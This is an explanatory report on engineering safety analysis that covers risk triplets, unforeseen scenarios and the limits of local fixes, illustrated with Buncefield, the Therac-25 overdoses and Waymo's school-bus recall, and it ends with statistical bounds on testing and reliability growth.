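# Fixing foreseen hazards and covering unforeseen accident scenarios in safety analysis

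## Hazards, scenarios and what a safety analysis does with them

A safety analysis is a study of how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. Engineers write one for a nuclear reactor, a chemical plant or an aircraft, usually before it goes into service. They list the ways things could go wrong, estimate how likely and serious each one is, and add equipment or rules until the remaining risk looks tolerable.

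Industries use different terms for the parts of a safety analysis, so a small example will help define them. A pump fills a tank with a flammable solvent. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank serves as the level sensor, because the pressure there rises with the height of the liquid. The gauge sends its reading to an automatic shut-off, which stops the pump when the tank is 95 per cent full. It also sends the reading to a screen, where an operator watches the level and can stop the pump by hand.

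A *loss* is an outcome to be prevented, such as death, injury or lasting damage. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside the system are unfavourable. For the tank, the hazard is solvent outside it. A spill may do no harm on a cold, still day with nobody nearby, but the same spill may kill a welder working next to it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for one method of hazard analysis, separates hazard from loss because designers control the system but have little control over its surroundings. For example, engineers at a nuclear plant can keep radioactive material inside the plant, but they cannot choose the wind direction.

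The handbook also treats a broken component as a cause of a hazard, not a hazard, so "sensor failure" does not belong on the tank's list of hazards. It makes this distinction because analysts who start with broken parts easily overlook accidents in which nothing broke. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

Scenarios are far more numerous. A *scenario* is a particular sequence of events and conditions that leads to a loss. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, advises analysts to describe the "as planned" scenario first and then look for points where events could depart from it. At the tank, the plan is that the pump starts, the level rises and the shut-off stops the pump at 95 per cent. If dirt blocks the gauge and the reading sticks at 60 per cent, the pump keeps running. The operator may or may not notice that the reading has not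 changed for ten minutes, and any spilled solvent may meet a spark or evaporate. Each sequence of these events that ends in harm is a separate scenario.

A *safeguard* is anything that stops a scenario or limits its harm, including equipment, software, rules and people. The shut-off and the operator are both safeguards, but they give less protection than they appear to because both rely on the same gauge. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place, including the risk from scenarios that nobody listed.

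### Risk as a set of triplets

Many engineers define risk as a single number, commonly the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. TU Delft's online textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives this version first, then a more general definition from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). The general definition is still used. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) cites it when describing risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios.

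Kaplan and Garrick start from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The set for the tank might have three members, with figures invented for illustration. This example measures all damage in money, although Kaplan and Garrick allow x to have several components, such as lives and property.

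| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Probability × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off jams, operator reacts late, small spill | 1 in 100 | €50,000 | €500 |
| Gauge sticks, large spill, no fire | 1 in 1,000 | €2 million | €2,000 |
| Gauge sticks, large spill, fire | 1 in 10,000 | €50 million | €5,000 |

The last column adds up to an expected loss of €7,500 a year. Kaplan and Garrick think it misleading to call that number the risk, because it treats a rare catastrophe as equal to a frequent minor loss. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing €50 million has the same expected loss as the small spill in the top row, but hardly any plant manager would consider the two equivalent. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. The analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting with the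 worst. At the tank, the yearly probability of losing €2 million or more is 1 in 1,000 plus 1 in 10,000, or 0.0011.

Either way, the total is a sum over the listed scenarios, so leaving one out has the same effect on the result as giving it a probability of zero.

Suppose that two years after the analysis the purchasing department switches to a solvent that is 10 per cent lighter. The gauge measures pressure, and a lighter liquid exerts less of it, so a completely full tank now reads 90 per cent. The shut-off, set at 95 per cent, never acts, and the operator thinks the tank still has room, although no part has failed. If this scenario has a probability of 1 in 2,000 a year and would cost €20 million, it adds €10,000 to the expected loss, more than the €7,500 that the analysts' table still shows for the three listed scenarios together. It also raises the yearly probability of losing €20 million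 or more from 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

Kaplan and Garrick point out that each entry on the list is really a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. A broad entry can therefore hide an omission, because it can be on the list with the wrong consequence beside it. This seems to have happened at Buncefield, an English fuel depot where a storage tank overflowed in 2005. *Lessons learned after disasters in the Chemical Industry*, a set of slides by Gowland, technical director of the European Process Safety Centre (EPSC), an association of chemical companies, compares the assumptions with what happened. The level transmitter was assumed to fail dangerously once in ten years, but it had failed 14 times in four months without remedial action. The high-level trip, the counterpart of the shut-off in the example, was assumed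 to fail on one demand in ten, but it was disabled. An overflow was expected to produce a pool fire, but it produced a huge vapour cloud explosion. Overflow had been foreseen, but the assumptions did not include a scenario in which it led to an explosion.

### A category for everything else

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 assessment of accident risks at American commercial nuclear plants, objected that any such list of scenarios is incomplete. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, the critic argues that the real list is infinite while any analysis is finite, and he worries about the scenarios the analysts never thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point about risk analysis but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. They argue that whatever society does instead also carries risks, and that an analysis of those risks would be incomplete too.

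Their remedy is to add a category, s with index N+1, which by definition contains every scenario not already on the list, making the list logically complete. They concede that this looks like a trick, but it replaces a rhetorical question with one that has a numerical answer: what probability should the analysts assign to "other"?

They answer it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. They can always use the fact that no scenario in the "other" category has occurred yet, at this plant or at similar ones. If one had, the analysts would have moved it to the list.

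The strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record. If accidents strike at random at a steady rate φ, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). If unlisted accidents at a tank came once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in twenty years would be only about 14 per cent, so analysts with a clean twenty-year record can largely discard that rate. The chance would be 99 per cent at a rate of 1 in 2,000 years and 99.9 per cent at 1 in 20,000 years. Twenty years of data from one tank are too few to distinguish those two rates, and for a large accident the difference matters a great deal. Data from a thousand similar tanks over the same twenty years would be enough to distinguish them easily, provided that the tanks really are similar and the analysts hear of every accident.

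The second proviso is doubtful. *Reducing Unknown Risk* (Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues, 2020), a review of how the chemical industry handles such risks, describes poor learning from accidents as widespread, with companies' inventories underrepresenting scenarios that have already happened in similar situations. Where an inventory has such gaps, "it would be on our list if it had ever occurred" is false, and the "other" category includes accidents that have already happened. A clean record is also evidence only about frequency, and the triplet requires a figure for how severe an unlisted accident would be as well.

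### Four meanings of "unforeseen"

In this report, a *foreseen scenario* is one that the analysts wrote down before it happened, whether or not they acted on it, and an *unforeseen scenario* is one missing from the analysis. These definitions don't explain why a scenario was missing, and the possible reasons are easily confused. The preface to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), for example, uses a single metaphor for events that people had not thought of, had ignored, or had considered unrealistic. At least four situations need to be distinguished, because different work would have caught each of them.

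Sometimes nobody had imagined the scenario. Lindhout and colleagues give the example of radiation sickness before 1900, when physicists had only just discovered ionising radiation. For a tank, the equivalent might be a reaction between the solvent and the seal that no chemist has yet observed.

In other cases somebody imagined the scenario but dismissed it. For example, an engineer at a review meeting asks whether vapour from a spill could drift as far as the road, the others think this absurdly improbable, and the minutes do not mention it. Lindhout and colleagues describe experts who acknowledge such a scenario and then accept it as residual risk for economic reasons. If the others at the meeting had recorded the scenario with a tiny probability, it would count as foreseen, and someone could at least correct an error in that probability.

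Other people may also know about a scenario that the team has missed. For example, another company's tank burst because insects had blocked its vent, but the report is in a journal that the team does not read. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate how risk depends on the observer with a case from Los Angeles, where somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching into the mailbox was safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was risky.

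The lighter solvent belongs to the last group, scenarios that a later change creates. This accident could not happen with the liquid that was in the tank when the analysts finished their work. They could have found it by asking what would happen if the liquid changed, but otherwise only a new review after the purchase would have found it. Lindhout and colleagues hold that changing conditions and new technology continuously create new scenarios, and conclude that hazard identification is never finished. A change also weakens the Bayesian argument for the "other" category, because twenty uneventful years with the old solvent are poor evidence about the new one.

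*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of surprising extreme event: those unknown to everyone, those unknown to the analysts but known to others, and those judged to have a negligible probability. These match the first three situations. Aven's scheme has no separate category for change over time.

Lindhout and colleagues divide scenarios differently, using a matrix from Gowland. One axis shows whether people are aware of a scenario, and the other shows whether the knowledge needed to understand it exists. The tank examples were added for this report.

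| | Knowledge exists | Knowledge is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| **People are aware** | Known known: the shut-off can jam. Design standards and checklists deal with it. | Known unknown: nobody is sure how the new solvent affects the seals. It calls for study and a conservative approach. |
| **People are not aware** | Unknown known: a blocked vent burst a tank elsewhere, or here, before the present staff arrived. Someone has to recover the knowledge. | Unknown unknown: nobody has thought of it. What helps is creativity and the habit of asking "what else?" |

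The matrix helps show that an unknown hazard may still be knowable. Lindhout and colleagues apply it to 44 types of hazard, drawn from regulators' experience in the Dutch chemical industry. They class 18 as unknown knowns and only eight as unknown unknowns, one of which is danger that nobody could know about. These figures count types of hazard rather than accidents or deaths, so they do not show how much of the risk lies in each cell.

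The matrix is less good at separating the four situations. Dangers that a company considers too unlikely to control share a cell with accidents that have occurred elsewhere but are missing from the company's inventory. To correct a bad probability judgement, the company has to examine it, and reading more accident reports may not do that. It is also odd to say that people were unaware of something they had discussed and rejected. Gowland's own description of the cell, things "we knew but have not followed up", fits that case better. Most hazards that come with change fall among the known unknowns, including those from new technology, loss of expertise when staff leave, and plants that run past their design life.

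### Two claims on the same effort

Analysts and engineers can work on the scenarios they have listed or try to cover those they have missed. For listed scenarios, they can install a better gauge, test the shut-off more often, or add a second operator on night fills. To cover unlisted ones, they can search longer, repeat the search after changes, or build protection that works whatever causes the spill, such as a wall around the tank to contain the solvent. Both kinds of work draw on the same budget and often on the same few people.

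The two uses of the engineers' time can move the calculated risk in opposite directions. Suppose a better gauge halves the probability of sticking. The expected loss in the table falls from €7,500 to €4,000, a cut of 47 per cent. Measured against the true total of €17,500, which includes the lighter solvent, the cut is 20 per cent. If the engineers instead spend those weeks searching and discover the problem with the solvent, the calculated risk rises by €10,000, although the tank is no more dangerous than before. The tank becomes safer once someone recalibrates the gauge. A manager whose performance is judged on the calculated figure therefore has a reason to prefer the better gauge, and Lindhout and colleagues remark that companies facing fierce competition dislike any surprise that could cost money.

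The example's result depends on its invented numbers. If the missing scenario were worth €100 a year, the search would have wasted time that the engineers could have spent on a gauge they knew was unreliable. Scenarios usually get onto a list because someone thought them likely or serious, so the list may well include most of the risk. Buncefield supports both concerns, since the explosion was outside the assumptions and the transmitter had been visibly failing for months.

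A system's total risk comes partly from the scenarios its analysts wrote down and partly from the many others, each perhaps very unlikely, that they did not. The proportion from each determines how much safer a plant, a hospital or an airline becomes by fixing identified problems one at a time, and whether those gains outweigh the risk from any new hazards the fixes introduce.

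## What a local fix changes, and how to tell whether it worked

A *local fix* is a change that prevents one identified scenario or a narrow group of them. Engineers often make local fixes after an accident because they know the specific sequence of events and only need to interrupt it at one point. How much risk the fix removes depends on which point they choose.

Suppose dirt blocks the gauge on the solvent tank, the reading sticks at 60 per cent, and the tank overflows without catching fire. The owners could respond at three levels of generality.

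A filter that keeps dirt out of the gauge would prevent the exact event. But the gauge could still stick because of corrosion or a faulty circuit, and the filter would do nothing about the lighter solvent.

They could prevent the whole class of events, here any overflow during filling, whatever the cause. A float switch near the top of the tank could cut the power to the pump. It responds to the liquid's surface, not the pressure at the bottom, so it would work if the gauge stuck or the shut-off jammed. It would also work with the lighter solvent, even if nobody had thought of that scenario.

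Or they could remove the hazard by replacing the solvent with a water-based cleaner that is neither flammable nor toxic. An overflow would then only make a mess, and so would a leak unrelated to filling, such as one from a corroded seam or a forklift puncture.

The expected loss at the tank, including the lighter solvent, was €17,500 a year. Suppose, using two invented figures, that dirt causes half of all stuck readings and that the float switch fails one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to the gauge or the shut-off.

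| Level | Change at the tank | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | €17,500 |
| Exact event | Filter on the gauge | €14,000 |
| Class of events | Independent float switch | €1,750 |
| Hazard | Harmless cleaner instead of solvent | Close to zero |

Broader changes are not always possible. The plant may need that particular solvent, and a machine that treats cancer with radiation has to produce radiation. Engineers also choose how widely to define a class. They could define one as "overflows caused by a stuck gauge", but a fix for that class would still miss the lighter solvent. The wider the class, the less the fix depends on the engineers having found the right cause.

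They do not always find it, and the fix can then fail even on its own target. A fix can also fail if the hazard is described too narrowly, because the same harm may then happen in a slightly different way. It may also depend on another part that fails. If the float switch sent its signal through the existing shut-off instead of straight to the pump's power supply, a jammed shut-off would stop both from working.

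### The Therac-25 and the wrong diagnosis

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. AECL installed eleven in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

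The machine had a turntable that moved equipment into the path of the beam. For electron treatment, magnets on the turntable spread the beam to a safe concentration. For X-rays, the beam struck a target and then passed through a cone-shaped filter that absorbed much of its output, so this mode needed about 100 times as much beam current. The basic danger was a beam of that strength with the turntable in the wrong position. Three small switches reported the turntable's position to the computer. Such machines traditionally also had electromechanical interlocks to confirm the position, but AECL had replaced many of these with software checks.

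In July 1985 a woman in Hamilton, Ontario, came for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed. Operators normally did this because the machine malfunctioned often and usually harmlessly. The operator tried four more times and saw the same display each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

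AECL could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected that one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position had failed briefly. When its engineers simulated such a failure, they found a design weakness that let an error in a single switch give the computer an ambiguous position. They changed the signal so that it would remain unambiguous if any one switch failed, and added a software check on whether the turntable was moving. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in its final report that it could not be firm about the cause, and its quality assurance manager testified that tests of the switch had been inconclusive.

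Four more overdoses followed. AECL modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985, and in December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. When the hospital asked about it, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in March and April 1986, and no one found a software fault until after the second overdose. In January 1987 a second Yakima patient received an overdose, which the FDA attributed to a different software fault.

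Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, because the machine's behaviour and the injuries resembled those in a later Yakima accident, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, AECL repaired a real weakness that was unrelated to the accident. Leveson and Turner also suggest that the factor of 100,000 may have come from combining the switch's failure probability with those of other interlocks. Such a calculation leaves out software, as did AECL's original 1983 safety analysis, which assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors.

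In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a better fix, a device independent of the computer to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for one in November. Such a device would have guarded against a misplaced turntable whether a switch or the software was at fault, so AECL could have installed one before finding the cause. It did not do so then. The bureau also wanted the machine to end treatment after a dose-rate malfunction instead of allowing retries, but AECL only cut the number of retries from five to three.

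The same argument came up after the Tyler accidents, when AECL proposed corrections for the fault found there. In February 1987 an FDA official wrote that the plan could reasonably be expected to correct the Tyler deficiencies, but that the agency could not be confident about other faults. Leveson and Turner report that the final plan included the turntable device and a hardware circuit that detects unsafe radiation levels and halts the beam after one pulse. The circuit addresses a whole class of accidents because it responds to the radiation itself, whichever fault produced it. Another FDA official could not say that every dangerous software problem had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

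### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, made a much better diagnosis than AECL, but its cars kept breaking the law it was trying to make them obey.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm, near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about two million miles a week and judged other such incidents very likely.

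Waymo had by then noticed an increase in these events, and it explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files for a recall. Waymo's software already had features to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. The change was meant as an improvement, but afterwards the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the road.

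The fix made the cars prioritise staying stopped over clearing the road when a bus had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The same update included other improvements to how the cars behaved around school buses. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The filing lists 12 related citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

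The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It had counted 19 violations by 20 November, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that a student was still in the road during one of the five. These five are weak evidence against the fix because installation took until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old software.

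Later violations are harder to explain away. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a car that slowed but did not stop on 19 December while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

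NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these cases in detail. It is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. The car then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, three of them before the car sent its question.

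The fault described in the recall filing does not appear in this account. The car stopped and waited, as the November software was supposed to make it do, and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The fix may have worked perfectly that morning if its purpose was to keep the car from driving on because the software classified it as blocking the bus. But it failed if its purpose was to keep the car from passing a stopped school bus, because that also depended on a human check, which failed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and one well-documented event cannot explain the others.

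The district had asked for a broader measure. It wanted Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have prevented most of the cars' encounters with stopped school buses, even if no one knew why the cars were passing them. It would also have removed much of the day's taxi service, and Waymo refused. Waymo has accepted similar restrictions for other problems, limiting where its cars could go while it worked on software to keep them from driving into standing water and entering closed freeway construction zones.

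On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that summarises the regulator's filing (RQ26006), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but treated the total as confidential. NHTSA still has to assess the remedy and establish what caused the later incidents, so the query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

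The rate of incidents could have fallen even though "a majority" came after the update, because the period afterwards was much longer than the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the installation. A fault that had become three times rarer could still produce most of its incidents in the longer period. The Austin figures suggest some improvement, with five violations in the 15 days from 5 November and five in the next eight weeks, which included the winter holidays. That fits Waymo's statement to The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the software update, although the counts are too small to show how large the improvement was. The later violations are inconsistent with the idea that the November update solved the problem.

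### How many clean encounters a fix needs

A violation after a fix shows that the fix did not eliminate the problem. A period without violations is harder to interpret, because a rare fault would produce such periods even without the fix.

There is a simple rule for this. Suppose a car passes a stopped bus illegally with probability p at each encounter, and that the encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

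(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular disaster in their own operations. Kaplan and Garrick use a clean record in a similar way to judge the "other" category, but they count years instead of encounters.

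After 30 clean encounters the bound is 3/30, or 10 per cent (the exact equation gives 9.5 per cent), so the cars could still be passing one stopped bus in ten. After 3,000 it is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand.

Whether either result is reassuring depends on how often the fault occurred before. Suppose the old software failed at one stopped bus in 500, an invented figure. It would have got through thirty encounters without a violation 94 per cent of the time, so thirty clean encounters after an update are almost no evidence that the update worked. It would have got through 3,000 without a violation only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the time. Waymo would need about 1,500 clean encounters to bring the bound down to the old rate, and about 15,000 to support a claim that the failure had become ten times rarer.

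A count of violations alone cannot distinguish a fleet that fails once in a hundred encounters from one that fails once in a hundred thousand but drives far more. Anyone checking Waymo's fix therefore needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars have encountered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks for this number for each vehicle, along with the software version in each incident and the role of remote assistance.

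"No citations since March" is also weaker evidence than a clean record of encounters. School buses hardly run in the summer, so eight calendar months include less than eight months of school bus service. A citation also requires somebody to see the violation and report it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but other districts may have none. Waymo found even the first event in its recall filing through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation. Waymo also says it has improved the cars' behaviour. If it changed the software or the remote-assistance procedure after November, a clean record since March would be evidence for the later changes and not for the fix in the recall.

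The encounters also have to resemble the ones that matter. Thirty runs past seven parked buses in one car park on one afternoon are not thirty independent encounters, because the light and the road layout hardly vary between them. The Therac-25's hours of use had the same problem as evidence of safety. AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. According to an FDA official quoted by Leveson and Turner, two of the known faults did harm only when an operator acted within a very narrow interval of time. Hours of use in which no operator did so added almost nothing to n.

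Some safety claims are too strong for any operating record to confirm. If the Therac-25 had originally given an overdose once in 10,000 treatments (again an invented rate), a 100,000-fold improvement would mean one overdose in a billion treatments. To confirm that rate with the 3/n rule, the eleven machines would have to give three billion treatments without an overdose.

Engineers who make a claim that large have to support it by showing how the failure happens. They can produce the fault in the old version, apply the fix, and repeat the same conditions to see whether the fault returns. AECL could not take the first step because it never reproduced the Hamilton malfunction. Waymo identified a mechanism and says it validated the software before installing it, which is much stronger evidence that this particular fault is gone. That validation would not have shown what would happen when a remote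 assistant looked at a school bus with its lights flashing and answered "No".

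## How many rare scenarios can outweigh the common ones

Even a perfect fix removes only its own scenario's share of the risk. Fixing a scenario that caused a third of a system's accidents is valuable, but fixing one of ten thousand equally rare scenarios leaves the system about as dangerous as before.

A *long tail* is a large number of individually rare scenarios whose combined probability is not small. Suppose a jammed shut-off makes the solvent tank overflow once in 100 years, and there are 500 other ways for the tank to spill, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. Together the 500 cause a spill about once in 20 years, five times as often as the jam, although an analyst could justify leaving out any one of them as negligible. A long list of rare scenarios is not a long tail if their combined probability is small. If each of the 500 had a probability of 1 in 10 million a year,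 together they would cause a spill only about once in 20,000 years, and the jam would still cause most spills.

### Rare scenarios and large losses

A long tail describes how often scenarios occur, while *heavy-tailed severity* means that a few very large losses make up much of the total harm. Either can exist without the other. A delivery robot might get stuck in thousands of odd ways that each delay it by a few minutes. Earthquakes are a single entry on a list of scenarios, but one earthquake can do more damage than the previous hundred combined.

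A common model of heavy-tailed severity is a power law. If the smallest loss that counts is one unit, the chance that a loss exceeds x units is

P(X > x) = x^(−a), for x ≥ 1

Very large losses become more common as a gets smaller. One loss in 100 exceeds 10 units when a = 2, compared with one in 10 when a = 1.

The mean loss is the area under the curve of P(X > x). The stretch from 0 to 1 contributes 1, because every loss is at least one unit, and the rest is an integral:

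E[X] = 1 + ∫₁^∞ x^(−a) dx = a/(a − 1), if a > 1

If a is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. Splitting the mean by size of loss shows why.

| Size of loss | Contribution to the mean, a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.018 | 2.3 | 21.6 |
| All sizes | 2 | infinite | infinite |

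Each row covers losses ten times as large as the row above. With a = 2, those losses are 100 times rarer, so each row contributes a tenth as much as the one above and the total approaches 2. With a = 1, they are ten times rarer, so every row contributes the same amount and the total grows without limit as rows are added. With a = 0.5, each row contributes more than the one above.

Heavy-tailed losses can therefore have a finite mean. At a = 1.1 the mean is 11 units, though the average of a short record of losses will usually be lower, because the few losses that make up much of the mean may not have happened yet. Real losses have a ceiling, such as the number of people living near a plant, so an infinite mean exists only in the model. But when a is below 1, the mean depends heavily on the ceiling chosen. With a = 0.5, capping losses at 1,000 units gives a mean of about 62, and capping them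 at a million gives about 2,000.

The usual models of finding and fixing faults count dangerous events without weighting them by severity. If severity is heavy-tailed, the count can fall steeply while most of the expected loss remains.

### What finding and fixing removes

Suppose a car faces N scenarios, and scenario i occurs at random at a steady rate of r_i per mile. Whenever one occurs for the first time, engineers fix it perfectly. After T miles, scenario i is still a danger only if it has not occurred yet, and the probability of that is e^(−r_i·T), the formula that also gave the chance of a clean record at the tank. If the scenario is still there it adds r_i to the rate of dangerous events, and if the engineers have fixed it, it adds nothing. The expected remaining rate is therefore

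R(T) = Σ r_i · e^(−r_i·T)

Scenarios much more common than once in T miles almost all disappear from this sum, while those much rarer than that almost all stay.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, used two cases to show how much depends on N (*Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, 2018). In both, the car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He arrived at a billion by assuming one critical mishap per 100 million miles and a test of up to ten times that distance.

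| | 100 scenarios | 100,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between occurrences of any one scenario | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises before the test | 1 million | 1 million |
| Expected occurrences of each scenario in the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of scenarios seen at least once | over 99.99% | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

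With 100 scenarios, the remaining rate is 100 × 10⁻⁸ × e⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per mile. That figure is an average. Most likely the engineers have fixed all 100 scenarios and the rate is zero, but there is about a 1 in 220 chance that one is left.

With 100,000 scenarios, the remaining rate is 100,000 × 10⁻¹¹ × e^(−0.01), or 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ per mile. The engineers have made about 1,000 correct fixes, which have lowered the rate by about 1 per cent. They would need about 69 billion miles to halve the original rate.

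Real scenarios do not all have the same rate. Suppose 50 more common scenarios together cause half of the surprises, and 50,000 rarer ones cause the other half. A billion miles of testing removes the first half but hardly any of the second, so the interval between surprises rises to about two million miles and stays there for a very long time. Progress looks excellent at first, and the early figures don't show that it will stop. Koopman calls this a heavy-tail testing ceiling, although his "heavy tail" refers to a distribution of how often surprises occur, which this report calls long-tailed. He argues in the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety simply by repeating a cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Others dispute what follows from the mathematics, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after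 the suggestion that the real world has this distribution.

The model makes the engineers' task too easy in some respects, because it assumes that they notice every surprise, that the first repair always works and never creates a new hazard, and that the roads do not change. It also makes the task too hard by assuming that each fix removes only one scenario. If the 100,000 scenarios fell into 100 classes of 1,000, and each fix covered a whole class, Koopman's second case would become his first. N therefore depends on how many scenarios each fix covers as well as on the world. For example, a mattress and a sofa in the road are two scenarios for a car that has to learn each object separately, but one for a car that stops for anything large.

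### A limit that needs only the number of faults

Nobody can measure the rate of a scenario that has never occurred. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) derived a limit for software without needing such rates.

A single fault contributes r·e^(−rT) to the remaining failure rate. If r is very small, the contribution is small because the fault seldom causes a failure. If r is very large, the contribution is small again, because the fault has almost certainly shown itself and gone. The worst fault lies in between. The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rT)·e^(−rT), which is zero at r = 1/T, and there the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so for N faults

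R(T) ≤ N/(eT)

The remaining rate reaches the limit only if all N faults happen to have a rate of exactly 1/T.

For Koopman's first case, the bound guarantees an average of at least 27 million miles between surprises. The true figure is about 22 billion, but 27 million is still 27 times the average before any fixes, and calculating it requires only the number 100 and the length of the test. The bound is useless in the second case because it guarantees only 27,000 miles, less than the million miles the car averaged before any fixes.

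The bound improves on the starting rate only if N, the number of scenarios, is less than e times the number of surprises the car would have had without any fixes. A billion miles at one surprise per million miles gives 1,000 surprises, so N must be less than about 2,700.

The proof assumes that the pattern of use is stable, so the rates stay constant; that engineers correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure; and that removing one fault does not change the rates of the others. Bishop and Bloomfield also worked out what happens when some of these assumptions fail. If a fault has to cause d failures before anyone identifies it, the bound is d times as high. If a faulty correction introduces a new fault, exposure to that fault starts on the day of the correction. If users move to a part of the software they have not used before, exposure there also starts from zero, and the failure rate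 can jump before it falls again.

The bound has been compared with several failure records. In one experiment with a stable pattern of inputs and 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum, and the only one far below it was caused by a faulty correction. Tropico-R, a telephone switching system, at times did better than the bound by more than a factor of ten, but it did worse than the bound after long use, apparently because newly installed switches were activating faults that the older ones had not.

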